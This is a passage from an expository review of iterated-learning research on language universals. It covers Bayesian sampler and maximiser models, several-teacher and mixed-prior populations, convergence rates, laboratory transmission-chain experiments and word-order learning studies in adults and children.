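Unlike samplers, which sometimes adopt a language they have good reason to think is wrong, maximisers always adopt the language that is most probable given the data. Replacing samplers with maximisers makes a surprising difference. Kirby, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths published the best-known analysis of maximisers in 2007.

Suppose there are only two languages, A with prepositions and B with postpositions. Every learner has a prior of 0.6 for A and hears a single phrase. Sometimes the speaker slips or the learner mishears, so the learner hears the other language's kind of adposition.

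If 10% of phrases are misleading, a learner who hears a preposition gives A a probability of (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 0.93. After a postposition, the probability of A is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 0.14. A sampler learning from a speaker of A hears a preposition nine times out of ten, and so adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14, or about 0.85. The table gives all the transition probabilities. The long-run share of A is the probability of switching from B to A divided by the sum of the two switching probabilities.

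| Learners | Misleading phrases | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samplers | 10% | 0.852 | 0.148 | 0.222 | 0.778 | 60% |
| Samplers | 45% | 0.604 | 0.396 | 0.594 | 0.406 | 60% |
| Maximisers | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Maximisers | 45% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

With samplers, the distribution of languages converges to the prior at any noise level. When 10% of phrases are misleading, maximisers adopt the language suggested by the one phrase they hear. Each language then loses a tenth of its learners to the other in every generation, so the two become equally common and the bias has no effect. When 45% are misleading, A still has a probability of 0.55 after a learner hears a postposition, so every maximiser adopts A whatever they hear.

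Maximisers change from one behaviour to the other when the proportion of misleading phrases passes 1 minus the prior, here 40%. On either side of that threshold, the strength of the bias does not affect the result. When 45% of phrases are misleading, a weak bias (a prior of 0.56) makes A universal, just as a prior of 0.99 would. When 10% are misleading, even a strong bias (a prior of 0.89) leaves the two languages equally common. The strength of learners' bias therefore cannot be inferred from the strength of a universal alone.

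Real languages overlap more than A and B do. Griffiths and Kalish also considered pairs of languages that agree about some utterances. By their formula, if the two languages agree half the time and 5% of utterances are misleading, maximisers end up choosing A about 95% of the time for any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.95. When learners hear only what both languages share, they can rely only on the prior, so a maximiser always chooses A, even if the prior is 0.51.

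The amount of data matters for maximisers too. If each learner in the 45% case hears three phrases instead of one, three postpositions in a row are enough to make B the more likely language, and the long-run share of A falls from 100% to about 90%. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found the same effect in a model of regularity in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, the 2006 forerunner of their better-known paper. In their model, each language used one of four classes of expression for each of four meanings. The classes were comparable to four ways of forming the past tense, and a fully regular language used the same class for all four meanings.

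Learners had only a slight preference for regularity, giving each fully regular language 1.7 times the prior probability of each fully irregular one. Only 4 of the 256 possible languages were fully regular, and their combined prior probability was about 2.3%. With samplers, their share would have settled at that figure. With maximisers and 5% noise, it reached 58% when each learner heard ten examples, 70% with six and 84% with three. Fewer examples favoured regularity because a learner can pick up a regular pattern from any example of it, but an exception survives only if the learner hears it. In a version with eight meanings, some much more frequent than others, irregular forms were concentrated among the frequent meanings. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses.

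The 2007 paper also varied the strength of the preference. According to Kirby's summary in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, the strength made no difference to the languages that emerged, but the amount of data did. Learners still needed some preference for regularity, because with an entirely flat prior no type of language had an advantage. A universal of this kind is therefore evidence of a bias and its direction, but not of its size.

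Strong universals require strong biases if people learn more like samplers, but weak biases from general-purpose learning could be enough if they learn more like maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish took sampling seriously because people match probabilities in many experiments. If one outcome occurs 70% of the time, they predict it about 70% of the time instead of always. But a maximiser has the best chance of ending up with the teacher's language, and some standard ways of training neural networks can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish left the question open for language learning.

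Maximising also affects what kind of bias is likely to evolve. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes simulations by Bill Thompson, Kirby and Kenny Smith in which learners inherited their prior genetically and had more offspring if they spoke like those around them. One population began with no preference between two types of language, and another could learn only one type. Both ended with nearly everyone speaking the same type and with only a very weak innate preference for it. Once transmission had amplified a weak bias, a stronger one brought no advantage, and random mutations weakened it. This argument would be weaker for samplers who learn from a single teacher, because a stronger bias does change which languages they speak.

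### More than one teacher

The convergence proof assumes that each learner has one teacher, or at least hears only speakers of one language. Most children hear many people. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) kept the samplers and the two languages but drew each utterance from a different, randomly chosen member of the previous generation.

With a prior of 0.6, three utterances per learner and 5% noise, the population no longer settled at 60% A. Almost everyone ended up speaking the same language. That language was A if more than about 45% of the first generation spoke A, and B otherwise, even though every learner was biased against B.

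The majority language gains speakers in every generation because these learners assume they are hearing a single language. Suppose a learner hears two utterances typical of A and one typical of B. At 5% noise, each utterance changes the odds by a factor of 19. The B utterance cancels one of the A utterances, leaving odds of 19 to 1 for A, which the prior raises to 28.5 to 1. The learner therefore adopts A with a probability of about 97%, although only two of the three utterances supported it.

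When the languages started with equal numbers of speakers, a prior of just 0.51 for A led to 98% A. More data strengthened this effect because learners can identify the majority language more reliably from a larger sample. With maximisers in a single chain, more data has the opposite effect.

Smith's universal holds within one community, whereas linguists compare many. Competition between A and B makes each community uniform, but it does not by itself make all communities alike. If many separate communities started with every possible mixture of A and B equally often, about 55% of them would end up speaking A and 45% speaking B. A linguist who surveyed them would see two common types and, at most, a slight tendency toward A.

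In a larger model with 27 languages, Smith found that the languages' ranking by frequency could even differ from their ranking by prior probability. Some languages with a high or middling prior ended up rarer than languages with the lowest prior, partly because they lost speakers to similar languages that were more popular. Earlier work had suggested that in single chains of maximisers the two rankings match, even if the sizes of the differences between languages do not. When learners have several teachers, linguists cannot assume that the more common of two patterns is the one that learners prefer.

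Smith acknowledged that his learners were unrealistic because they had to choose one grammar even when the evidence came from speakers of two. David Burkett and Griffiths addressed this limitation in *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers* (2010). Their learners knew that different teachers might speak different languages, and could learn several themselves. When the learners expected strongly enough to meet more than one language, the outcome again reflected their biases, as it does in single chains. Children in bilingual homes learn two languages, so the assumption is reasonable for languages as different as English and Japanese. It is less clear whether a child who hears two competing word orders from neighbours treats them as two grammars or as one grammar with noise.

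### Learners who differ

The proof also assumes that all learners have the same prior. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) drops this assumption. Its samplers learn how often speakers follow a grammatical rule, and each hears ten sentences from the previous one. Half have a weak bias and expect speakers to follow the rule 67% of the time, while the other half have a strong bias and expect 9%.

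The mixed chain settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two expectations. The weak bias counted for as much as three sentences heard in advance, two of which followed the rule. The strong bias counted for as much as eleven, one of which followed it. After hearing ten sentences, five of which followed the rule, a learner with the weak bias would estimate 7/13, or 54%, and one with the strong bias 6/21, or 29%. What learners heard influenced those with the weak bias far more, so by the end they were following the rule only 36% of the time, close to half the rate they had originally expected.

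A small minority of learners can have a large effect on a language. When 95% of the learners had no preference and 5% expected the rule to hold almost without exception, speakers in the chain ended up following it nearly 80% of the time, although learners on average expected it to hold only about 52% of the time. Maximisers with the same mixture of biases followed the rule almost always. In principle, a universal could therefore reflect a bias that most people don't have. But the minority would have to exist in nearly every community, or the pattern would appear only in some of them. Children, or adults learning a second language, might be such a minority.

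Navarro and colleagues also describe a case in which all the learners share a prior but misjudge their evidence, such as a jury in which each member sees how the previous one voted and gives that vote too much weight. The same calculation applies to languages A and B. Suppose no phrase is ever misleading, but every learner believes that 10% are. Samplers with a prior of 0.6 then end at 67% A instead of matching the prior, because the proof requires speakers to produce phrases with the same probabilities, p(d | h), that learners assume.

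Smith (2025) says in the encyclopedia article *Iterated Learning* that the outcome exactly mirrors the learners' prior only in some restricted cases, and lists the effect of differing biases among learners as an open question. Laboratory experiments with chains of real people instead of simulated learners face the same difficulty, since the participants are unlikely to share a single prior.

### A world to talk about

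In the models described so far, the things people talk about carry no information about which language is right. Amy Perfors and Danielle Navarro dropped this assumption in 2014. Suppose the objects around a community are clearly either large or small, but come in every shade of colour. A learner may reasonably expect the language's words to distinguish sizes, even before hearing anyone use them. Navarro and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the chain ends close to the distribution learners would reach by combining their prior with the structure of the world.

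The example of A and B illustrates this if A now divides objects by size and B divides them by colour. The prior odds for A are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. If the surroundings favour A by three to one in every generation, each learner starts from odds of 4.5 to 1, and samplers end at about 82% A. An investigator who mistook this figure for the prior would attribute to learners a bias that comes largely from their surroundings. This mistake is especially easy to make with universals about meaning, since all communities live among solid objects, have parents and see by daylight. Shared surroundings less obviously explain the order of verbs and adpositions.

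### Easier to learn and still rare

A pattern that is easier to learn than the alternatives can remain uncommon, even when all learners are alike and each learns from a single teacher. Rafferty, Griffiths and Ettlinger studied this with a mathematical model, simulations and an experiment in *Exploring the relationship between learnability and linguistic universals* (2011), and extended the work in *Greater learnability is not sufficient to produce cultural universals* (2013). They call a language more learnable if learners are more likely to learn it accurately from a speaker.

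When there are only two languages, the more learnable one must become the more common, because every learner who fails to acquire one ends up speaking the other. With three or more, the outcome also depends on which language learners acquire when they fail. Suppose 90% of learners of language A acquire it correctly, but only 80% of learners of B or C do. B and C resemble each other, so 19% of learners of B end up speaking C and only 1% end up speaking A. Likewise, 19% of learners of C end up speaking B and 1% end up speaking A. In each generation, A loses 10% of its speakers and gains only 1% of the speakers of B and C. Its share settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, although it is the easiest of the three to learn.

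Rafferty and her colleagues found that a distinctive item can disappear from a list passed from person to person, even though people remember it better than an ordinary item. This happens because people seldom produce a distinctive item again by accident once they have forgotten it.

A language that is easier to learn can also remain rare if it has many competitors. Suppose learners acquire language A correctly 90% of the time and each of 99 other languages 80% of the time, with every failure equally likely to lead to any other language. A ends up twice as common as any other language, but only about 2% of people speak it. The regular languages of Dowman and colleagues would be in the same position if their learners were samplers, because each has a higher prior than any irregular language, but there are only four of them.

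Linguists who have shown that people learn a pattern easily also need to know how many alternatives lack it, and what mistakes people make when learning those alternatives. For harmony, they would need to find out whether people who fail to learn a mixed word order shift to a harmonic one or to another mixed one. This matters less when the two alternatives differ minimally, such as prepositions and postpositions in an otherwise identical language, because people who fail to learn one usually learn the other.

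### How long an ancestor leaves its mark

These long-run proportions hold only after enough generations have passed. Until then, a language also reflects the one it descends from. In the example of A and B, samplers who start with B and 10% noise reach 54% A after five rounds of learning and 59% after ten. The remaining distance to the prior halves about every one and a half generations. With 1% noise, it halves only about every 16 generations. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, state the general rule that the less informative the data, the faster the chain converges. Without noise, nobody switches between A and B, so the condition for convergence fails and the community keeps speaking its founders' language indefinitely.

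Children learn their parents' language very accurately, so convergence might take a long time. Anna Rafferty, Griffiths and Dan Klein analyzed how long it would take in *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor* (2014). In their basic model, a language consists of n choices between two options, such as whether the verb comes before or after the object. Removing an ancestor's influence then takes on the order of n log n generations. They found the same rate for grammars that consist of n constraints ranked by importance.

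A simple case shows why the time needed to erase an ancestral language's influence grows a little faster than the number of features. Suppose a language has n features, and in each generation the data leave one randomly chosen feature undecided, which learners set according to their own bias. The ancestor's influence is gone once learners have reset every feature at least once. Almost every early generation resets a feature for the first time, but towards the end most generations reset features that have been reset before, and the last remaining feature takes n generations on average. The expected total is n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows like n log n. At 25 years per generation, 20 features take about 72 generations, or 1,800 years, and 100 features take about 519 generations, or 13,000 years.

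The order of growth is little help in estimating how many years convergence takes, because that depends on how often learners actually have to decide on a feature. If they do so in only one generation in ten, the 20-feature language takes 18,000 years to converge, much longer than the usual estimates for the age of the Indo-European family. Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein also found that convergence generally took longer as they made their assumptions more realistic.

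Languages that separated recently may share features because they inherited them, even if learners' biases would eventually have produced different proportions of those features across languages. Word order seems not to have reached its long-run proportions yet, since those that Jäger and Wahle projected from their estimated rates of change are far from today's. So even if people were perfect samplers with identical priors, a count of today's languages would give the wrong prior for word order. The rates of change would be a better guide, though they also reflect everything else that makes languages change.

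## Experiments that pass a language from person to person

Researchers can't follow a real language through ten generations of learners, but in a laboratory they can shorten a generation to a single session. In a transmission chain, the experimenter creates the first participant's study material, often at random. The participant studies it and takes a test, and the answers become the next participant's study material. Participants usually don't know that anyone else will learn from their answers. Researchers measure how accurately each person reproduces the previous person's answers and look for patterns that were not in the original material. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the method goes back at least to 1932, when the psychologist Frederic Bartlett used it to study how people change stories and pictures when they recall them.

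### Testing the method on known biases

If people learn like the samplers in the convergence theorem, their chains should end up reflecting their biases wherever the chains start. Testing this requires a task where the biases are already known. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Intergenerational knowledge transmission reveals inductive biases*, asked people to learn how one length depends on another. Earlier experiments had shown that people expect the two to rise together in a straight line. Each participant saw a horizontal bar, guessed the height of the vertical bar that went with it, and then saw the right answer. After 50 such trials, the participant made 50 more guesses without feedback, and these became the right answers shown to the next participant.

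The 288 participants formed 32 chains of nine people. The first person in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random pairing of widths and heights. Twenty-eight chains ended with a rising line, including 20 of the 24 that had started with something else. The other four were producing a falling line when the experiment stopped, and three of them had started with one. This is good evidence that the bias favors rising lines. Measuring the prior probability of a falling line would take far more data, as Kalish and his co-authors acknowledged.

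Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, came closer to measuring a prior. Their participants saw two members of an invented species of amoeba and chose which two others belonged to it. The eight possible amoebae had nuclei that were round or square, black or white, and large or small. Each participant's own choices formed a chain, because the next two examples came from the species they had just chosen.

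Wherever the chains started, participants soon came to favour species defined by a single feature, such as a round nucleus. Only 6 of the 70 possible species are of this kind, but their estimated combined prior probability was about 69%. They are also the easiest species for people to learn. However, the priors did not match ease of learning exactly. The two hardest species to learn, in which no two members share more than one feature, each had almost as high a prior as a species of the second-easiest type. Griffiths and colleagues excluded 48 of their 117 participants, who seemed to be answering at random.

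### Twenty-seven words of an alien language

The best-known chains of this kind, reported by Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, transmitted words for 27 pictures. Each picture combined one of three shapes, one of three colours and one of three movements, such as a red square bouncing. The researchers gave each picture a random word of two to four syllables and told participants that the words came from an alien language. Participants studied 14 of the pictures with their words, seeing each six times, and then typed a word for all 27. The next participant studied a new random selection of 14 pictures with the words the previous participant had typed. There were four chains of ten people. Many participants did not notice that the test included pictures they had never studied.

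Transmission error is the number of letters that must change to turn one participant's word into the next participant's word for the same picture, divided by the length of the longer word. If one person types *tupim* and the next types *tupin*, the error is one letter in five, or 0.2. The average error over all pictures fell by 0.75 between the start and end of the chains, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some later participants made no errors, even on the 13 pictures they had not studied.

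The languages became easier partly by losing words. The four chains ended with 2, 4, 5 and 4 words instead of 27. The remaining words also came to follow a pattern. Without one, even a participant with only a few words to choose from could not have known which went with a new picture, so perfect scores would not have been possible. By the fourth generation of one chain, *tuge* meant anything moving horizontally. By the sixth, *poi* meant most spiralling things, with exceptions for some triangles and squares. Two generations later the exceptions had gone, and the only words besides *tuge* and *poi* were for bouncing things, one for each shape, so anyone who had seen half of the pictures could work out the words for the rest.

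Participants who forget a word may reuse one they remember. The next participant has one fewer word to learn, and the lost distinction is unlikely to return. The loss causes no difficulty within the chain, because participants never have to tell one another which picture they mean. All four chains stopped distinguishing colours, and one participant remarked that colour was "not important to these aliens". Children also tend to assume that new words refer to shapes, so the choice of which distinctions to drop may itself reflect a bias.

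In a second version, with four new chains, Kirby and his co-authors kept participants from passing on ambiguous words. If a participant had used one word for several pictures, the next participant saw it in training with only one of them, chosen at random. This time the languages ended with between 12 and 23 words, and the error still fell by 0.43.

The words had also acquired parts. In one chain, each of the ninth participant's words combined a piece for colour, a piece for shape and a piece for movement, with one exception (*renana*, for a bouncing red circle). A compositional language like this needs only nine pieces to name all 27 pictures, and someone who studies 14 pictures will usually see each piece several times. A language of 27 unrelated words cannot be passed on intact this way, because nobody can guess the 13 words they have not seen.

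The participants were university students who already spoke at least one compositional language, so they may have imposed its structure on the alien one. Kirby and colleagues replied that both versions of the experiment used similar participants and essentially the same task, yet only the filtered version produced words made of meaningful parts. The participants' native languages therefore cannot explain the whole result, but they could still explain why people who needed many distinct words built them from such parts.

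Four chains are also a very small sample. Beckner, Pierrehumbert and Hay (2017), in *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task*, reanalysed the filtered chains and found that the languages first became more compositional and then apparently less so. They saw no reason for the decline and attributed it to chance in a small dataset. They then ran 24 chains of ten people online, replacing the movements with groups of one, two or three objects. Compositionality increased again, but levelled off before the tenth generation. Chains near their stationary distribution would also level off, although ten generations are too few to rule out slow change afterwards. Some features acquired their own word parts earlier than others.

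Nearly all participants in such experiments are adults, but most people learn their first language as children. In 2018 Limor Raviv and Inbal Arnon ran similar chains with children as well as adults. The children's languages became systematic, in that similar pictures shared a word, but they did not become compositional. If children's biases shape languages, compositionality may be a universal that depends on something adults do better.

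### Learning from others and talking to them

Removing ambiguous words was an artificial substitute for communication. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, let participants communicate instead. According to *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, two people learned random words for pictures of three shapes with four textures. They then took turns, one sending a word and the other picking out the picture it referred to. In the chains, a new pair learned the words that one member of the previous pair had ended up using. In another condition, the same two people kept playing.

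The chains developed compositional words, with one part for the shape and another for the texture, while the fixed pairs kept a separate, unrelated word for each picture. Kirby and his co-authors concluded that compositional structure is a compromise between learning, which favours languages with a short description, and communication, which favours languages that keep meanings distinct. The language with the shortest description would use a single word for everything.

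Smith, Tamariz and Kirby had already obtained these results with simulated learners in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* (2013). The learners were Bayesian samplers with a prior that favoured simple languages, so languages with only one word had the highest prior probability. When the learners had no need to be clear, chains of them mostly ended with one word for everything. Pairs that avoided ambiguity but never met a new learner kept their original random words. Only chains of learners who avoided ambiguity ended with mostly compositional languages.

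The simulated learners had no native language, so compositional structure can emerge without one, though native language may still have influenced the human participants. The simulated learners preferred languages with a single word, and their bias determined only which of the unambiguous languages became common. A linguist who found compositional languages everywhere might wrongly infer from that universal that learners prefer them to all others.

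In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) questioned whether new learners are necessary for compositional structure to emerge. Other researchers had replicated the difference between chains and fixed pairs, including with invented sign languages. But each person in a fixed pair had only one partner and a small, unchanging set of pictures, so they had time to memorise everything. Raviv and colleagues formed six groups of four Dutch speakers, who changed partners after every round and described a set of scenes that grew from 8 to 23 during the game.

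Groups of four or eight people developed more compositional words even though nobody new joined. A combined analysis of 24 such groups attributed this mainly to having several partners. Each partner introduces different words, and the group can agree on a system more easily than on a long list. These participants were still learning, since they had to remember one another's words. But if adults develop structure whenever they have too much to remember, a universal need not arise from the way children acquire a language.

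### How much of the work memory does

In *Culture: Copying, Compression, and Conventionality*, Monica Tamariz and Simon Kirby used drawings to test the effect of memory. Each participant reproduced the previous person's abstract drawing, either with it in view or after it had been taken away. Copying errors changed the drawings in both conditions, but only the drawings made from memory became simpler. Tamariz and Kirby measured simplicity by how far a computer could compress the scanned images.

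Memory can also produce language-like patterns in non-linguistic material. In Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, people recalled meaningless sequences one at a time, with nobody to communicate with. As the sequences passed from person to person, they developed reusable chunks with statistical properties resembling those of language.

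*Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* (Wolters, Kirby and Arnon, 2025) replicated related experiments in a web browser. As before, some elements began to occur together reliably, as the syllables of a word do, and a few of the resulting units became much more frequent than the rest, as a few words are in every language. In most languages, frequent words also tend to be short. Participants' sequences showed the same tendency, but it did not grow over the generations. Wolters and colleagues suggest that the effort of producing words may be enough to explain it. A chain can therefore help to separate patterns that build up through repeated learning from those with another source.

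A limit on memory is a domain-general bias, so these results favour domain-general explanations of universals. But memory does not explain every preference that chains reveal. In the amoeba experiment, participants preferred species defined by one feature even though the examples and all the possible answers stayed on the screen together.

### Regular languages from irregular input

Speakers rarely choose between two forms completely at random. When such variation does arise, for instance because many speakers learned the language late, new learners often remove it, a process linguists call regularisation. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* (2016) describes a deaf child whose parents had learned American Sign Language late and used some of its grammar inconsistently. The child's signing was much more consistent than theirs, although it differed in places from standard American Sign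 Language.

Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught adults and six-year-olds an invented language in which nouns appeared unpredictably with or without a word like "the". Adults used these words about as often as they had heard them, while the children tended to settle on one consistent pattern. This difference suggests that children do more than adults to make languages regular.

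However, in *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2009), Hudson Kam and Newport found that adults also regularise if the inconsistency in their input is complicated enough. Chen and Schuler (2022) point out that children do not always regularise, and studies of real communities show them learning variable patterns from adults. It is also unclear why children would regularise more than adults. Many researchers have attributed this to children's limited memory, but *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (2017) notes that memory limits need not increase regularisation.

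Variation that individual adults seem to reproduce faithfully may still disappear over several generations of learners. Reali and Griffiths (2008), in *The Evolution of Frequency Distributions*, first tested 30 students individually. The students heard each of six objects named ten times, with two names in ratios from 10:0 to 5:5. They then chose a name for each object ten times. They chose names they had heard three times an average of 3.6 times, and names they had heard twice an average of 1.6 times. Only six students used a single name for each object.

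Reali and Griffiths then ran ten chains of five students on the same task. By the fourth generation, everyone was using just one name for each object. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the results, with a prior that favours using one name almost all the time. The best-fitting prior was easy to override because it had only a twentieth of the weight of a single naming. A learner with this prior who hears a name three times in ten expects to hear it about 30% of the time, and so appears to copy faithfully.

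The prior affects whether a name returns after it has disappeared. Suppose one participant uses the second name in all ten answers. If the next learner is a sampler with the fitted prior, the chance that they use the first name at least once in ten answers is about 2%. With a flat prior, which treats every proportion as equally likely, the chance is about 48%. A chain of learners with the fitted prior therefore loses variation and hardly ever regains it.

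Chance alone would eventually remove the variation too, because a learner who picks names at random in the proportions they observed will sometimes fail to produce a rare one. But if each learner makes ten such choices, only a tenth of the variation disappears in each generation on average, or about a third after four. The students lost all of it within four generations, so they were probably doing more than copying with random error.

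This experiment also provides evidence on whether people are samplers or maximisers. The sampling model predicted the next participant's answers correctly 41% of the time and the maximising model 30%. This suggests that people sample when choosing between two names, though they may not learn a grammar in the same way. The chains don't show where the preference for one name comes from. Reali and Griffiths allow that it could come from memory limits, a general way of learning or the participants' earlier experience with language.

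A language can also become predictable while keeping both competing forms. In 2010 Kenny Smith and Elizabeth Wonnacott taught adults a language with two plural markers that varied at random. People who learned the language on their own did not make the markers noticeably more predictable. But in chains, where each person learned from the previous person's output, each noun gradually settled on one of the two markers, much as English has "oxen" but "boxes". Someone surveying the resulting languages would find both markers in use and no random variation, even though no single learner had shown a clear preference for predictable marking.

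### Colour words

Most of these chains produce broad properties of language, such as regularity, which are hard to compare with a survey of grammars. Colour vocabularies allow a closer comparison, because researchers have recorded how speakers of many languages divide the same range of colours. In 2013 Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths showed people a few labelled examples from an invented system of colour terms and asked them to label other colours. Some of each person's answers became the examples for the next person. Over the generations, the invented systems came to resemble those of real languages.

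The participants already had colour words, which could have guided their answers. They also had the same colour vision as people everywhere, so their shared bias may come from perception rather than from how people learn words. They never had to communicate, so the experiment shows that learning and perception could produce the usual colour systems without any pressure to be understood. Speakers outside the laboratory face that pressure, and it could favour many of the same systems.

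## Experiments on whether people learn common patterns more easily

Transmission chains let weak preferences build up over many learners. To test whether a single person already favours a common pattern over a rare one, researchers teach people a small invented language. Adults might learn every version perfectly and show no preference if the training were complete and consistent, so researchers leave gaps or inconsistencies that learners must resolve themselves.

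One way to test for a bias is to train people on phrases that follow a main word order most of the time and the opposite order the rest of the time, at random. If learners regularise some main orders, using them even more often than they heard them, but not others, they have a bias towards the ones they regularise. Another way is to leave a type of phrase out of the training and ask people to guess its order. Several guesses fit what they have heard, so their choice depends on what they knew or preferred before the experiment. In both designs, that includes their knowledge of the languages they already speak.

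### Adjectives and numerals

According to Greenberg's Universal 18, languages that put numerals after the noun also put adjectives after it. This excludes one of the four possible combinations, adjectives before the noun and numerals after it, but at least two dozen languages use that combination.

| Main order | Example language | Share of languages | What adult learners did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
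| "red birds", "three birds" | English | 27% | Regularised it |
| "birds red", "birds three" | Thai | 52% | Regularised it |
| "birds red", "three birds" | French | 17% | Regularised it less |
| "red birds", "birds three" | Sinhala | 4% | Did not regularise it |

The last column comes from *Learning biases predict a word order universal* (Culbertson, Smolensky and Legendre, 2012). The researchers taught English-speaking students ten nouns, five adjectives and five numerals, all invented. Each student heard two-word phrases that followed one of the four combinations 70% of the time, and then described pictures. Students whose main order was harmonic, with the noun always first or always last, used it about 80% of the time. Students who mostly heard the Sinhala order shifted towards the harmonic orders. The researchers later replicated these results.

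Theories with absolute rules must either forbid the Sinhala order, which is wrong, or allow it, which leaves its rarity unexplained. In *Cognitive Biases, Linguistic Universals, and Constraint-Based Grammar Learning*, Culbertson, Smolensky and Wilson (2013) solved this problem with a prior that multiplies two factors. One makes a grammar less probable if it needs a special rule that puts numerals after nouns, as the Sinhala order does. (The Thai order doesn't, because a general rule puts the noun first in every phrase.) The other makes a grammar less probable if it varies unpredictably. Under this prior the Sinhala order is unlikely but learnable, and the model's predictions matched both the original results and the replication. The researchers considered the preference for regularity plausibly domain-general, but the bias against particular orders specific to language.

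Goldberg (2013), in *Substantive learning bias or an effect of familiarity?*, accepted the preference for harmony, since one rule is easier to learn than two. But the evidence for an additional bias against the Sinhala order was weak, because the overall difference between learners of the French and Sinhala orders was only marginally significant and came mainly from the numerals.

Goldberg thought that familiarity could explain this difference. English speakers often put an adjective after the word it modifies, as in "something blue", but they hardly ever do this with a numeral. In a corpus of 450 million words, Goldberg found about 25,000 examples of "something" followed by an adjective, but only 208 of a noun followed by a numeral that modified it (as in "guests two at a time"). Some students may also have known Spanish or Hebrew, which have the French order. The original researchers had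 asked participants about their languages, but only 23 replied, too few to tell whether this had affected the results.

### Does the preference come from English?

English speakers might also prefer harmony because English puts adjectives and numerals on the same side of the noun. They may expect a new language to do the same, even if it puts the noun first.

Culbertson and Newport (2015), in *Harmonic biases in child learners*, simplified the experiment for 48 English-speaking children aged six and seven. Over two days, a cartoon alien taught them four nouns, three adjectives and three numerals, using the main order 75% of the time. Of the 47 children with a clear preference, 40 favoured a harmonic pattern. Only 24 children had heard a mostly harmonic language, so at least 16 of the 40 were not just copying what they heard. These children made a non-harmonic language harmonic, usually by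 moving the numerals to the same side of the noun as the adjectives.

The children's preference was much stronger than the adults'. Some children heard an order in only a quarter of the numeral phrases and then used it most of the time. English alone does not explain this, because several children who had heard mostly English-like phrases switched to putting the noun first, while none switched the other way. But the children avoided the Sinhala order no more than the French one. If children's learning shapes languages, these results support a learning bias toward harmony, but not the additional bias that would explain Universal 18. In a follow-up, *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development* (2017), children made the language harmonic even when the input was consistently non-harmonic.

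In *A learning bias for word order harmony* (2020), Culbertson, Franck and colleagues then tested 90 children who spoke French or Hebrew. Both languages usually put adjectives after the noun and numerals before it, so children who followed their own language should have favoured a non-harmonic order. But 71 of the 90 favoured a harmonic order, and only 15 favoured the order of their own language. The preference for harmony therefore doesn't depend on growing up with a harmonic noun phrase.

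The adults' results were harder to interpret because most of them spoke a second language. Of 159 French- and Hebrew-speaking students, 120 favoured a harmonic pattern, but 82 of these chose the English order, and almost all the students knew English. Among 59 English speakers who also spoke a language such as French or Spanish, 33 favoured a harmonic pattern and 25 a non-harmonic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Goldberg was right to suspect that second languages matter. Harmony may still have had some influence, since 53% of the French and Hebrew speakers adopted the harmonic order of their second language, while only 33% of the English speakers adopted the non-harmonic order of theirs.

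Across the three experiments, only 20 of 308 participants favoured the Sinhala order. Culbertson, Franck and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to hear the noun before the adjective, because the meaning of an adjective like "tall" depends on the noun. They point out that 105 participants favoured the Thai order, which was as foreign to them as the Sinhala order. But the Thai order shares its adjective position with French and Hebrew, while the Sinhala order reverses both halves of their pattern. Transfer could therefore still explain part of the difference.

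The preference for harmony does not stop children from learning French. In recordings of five French children between the ages of one and three, the researchers found no word-order errors in 258 phrases with numerals and six errors in 704 phrases with adjectives, all six made by one child. They suggest that the bias matters mostly when the input varies, for example where speakers of two languages mix. This would fit reports that children raised with a Romance and a Germanic language misplace adjectives more often in the Romance one.

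The experiments also help separate learning from other explanations of harmony. Every phrase had only two words, so participants can't have been avoiding long distances between related words. However, they may have been reusing the structure of phrases they had just spoken, which is a habit of production rather than a preference for certain grammars. *A Simple Explanation for Harmonic Word Order* attributes harmony to frequency and argues that these results are also compatible with that account.

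It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond the noun phrase. Surveys find the strongest harmony between verbs and adpositions, which head different kinds of phrase, but these participants only had to keep the noun in one place. Xu and colleagues, who tested language models on such word orders, note that the human evidence comes from highly simplified languages.

### Guessing an order that nobody taught

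Harmony cannot explain all of Greenberg's Universal 20. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that it does not explain why "houses large five these" is more common than "houses these five large", since both put the noun first. The more common order may reflect how the words' meanings combine. In "these five large houses", "large" describes the houses, "five" counts the large houses, and "these" picks out the group of five. Both the English order and "houses large five these" keep each modifier next to the words it applies to.

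Culbertson and Adger (2014), in *Language learners privilege structured meaning over surface frequency*, tested this idea by teaching English speakers phrases in which a single adjective, numeral or demonstrative followed the noun, such as "hat blue" and "shoes two". The learners never heard two modifiers together, but then had to guess how to say "two blue shoes". They tended to choose "shoes blue two", which keeps the adjective next to the noun, over "shoes two blue", which keeps the English order of the modifiers.

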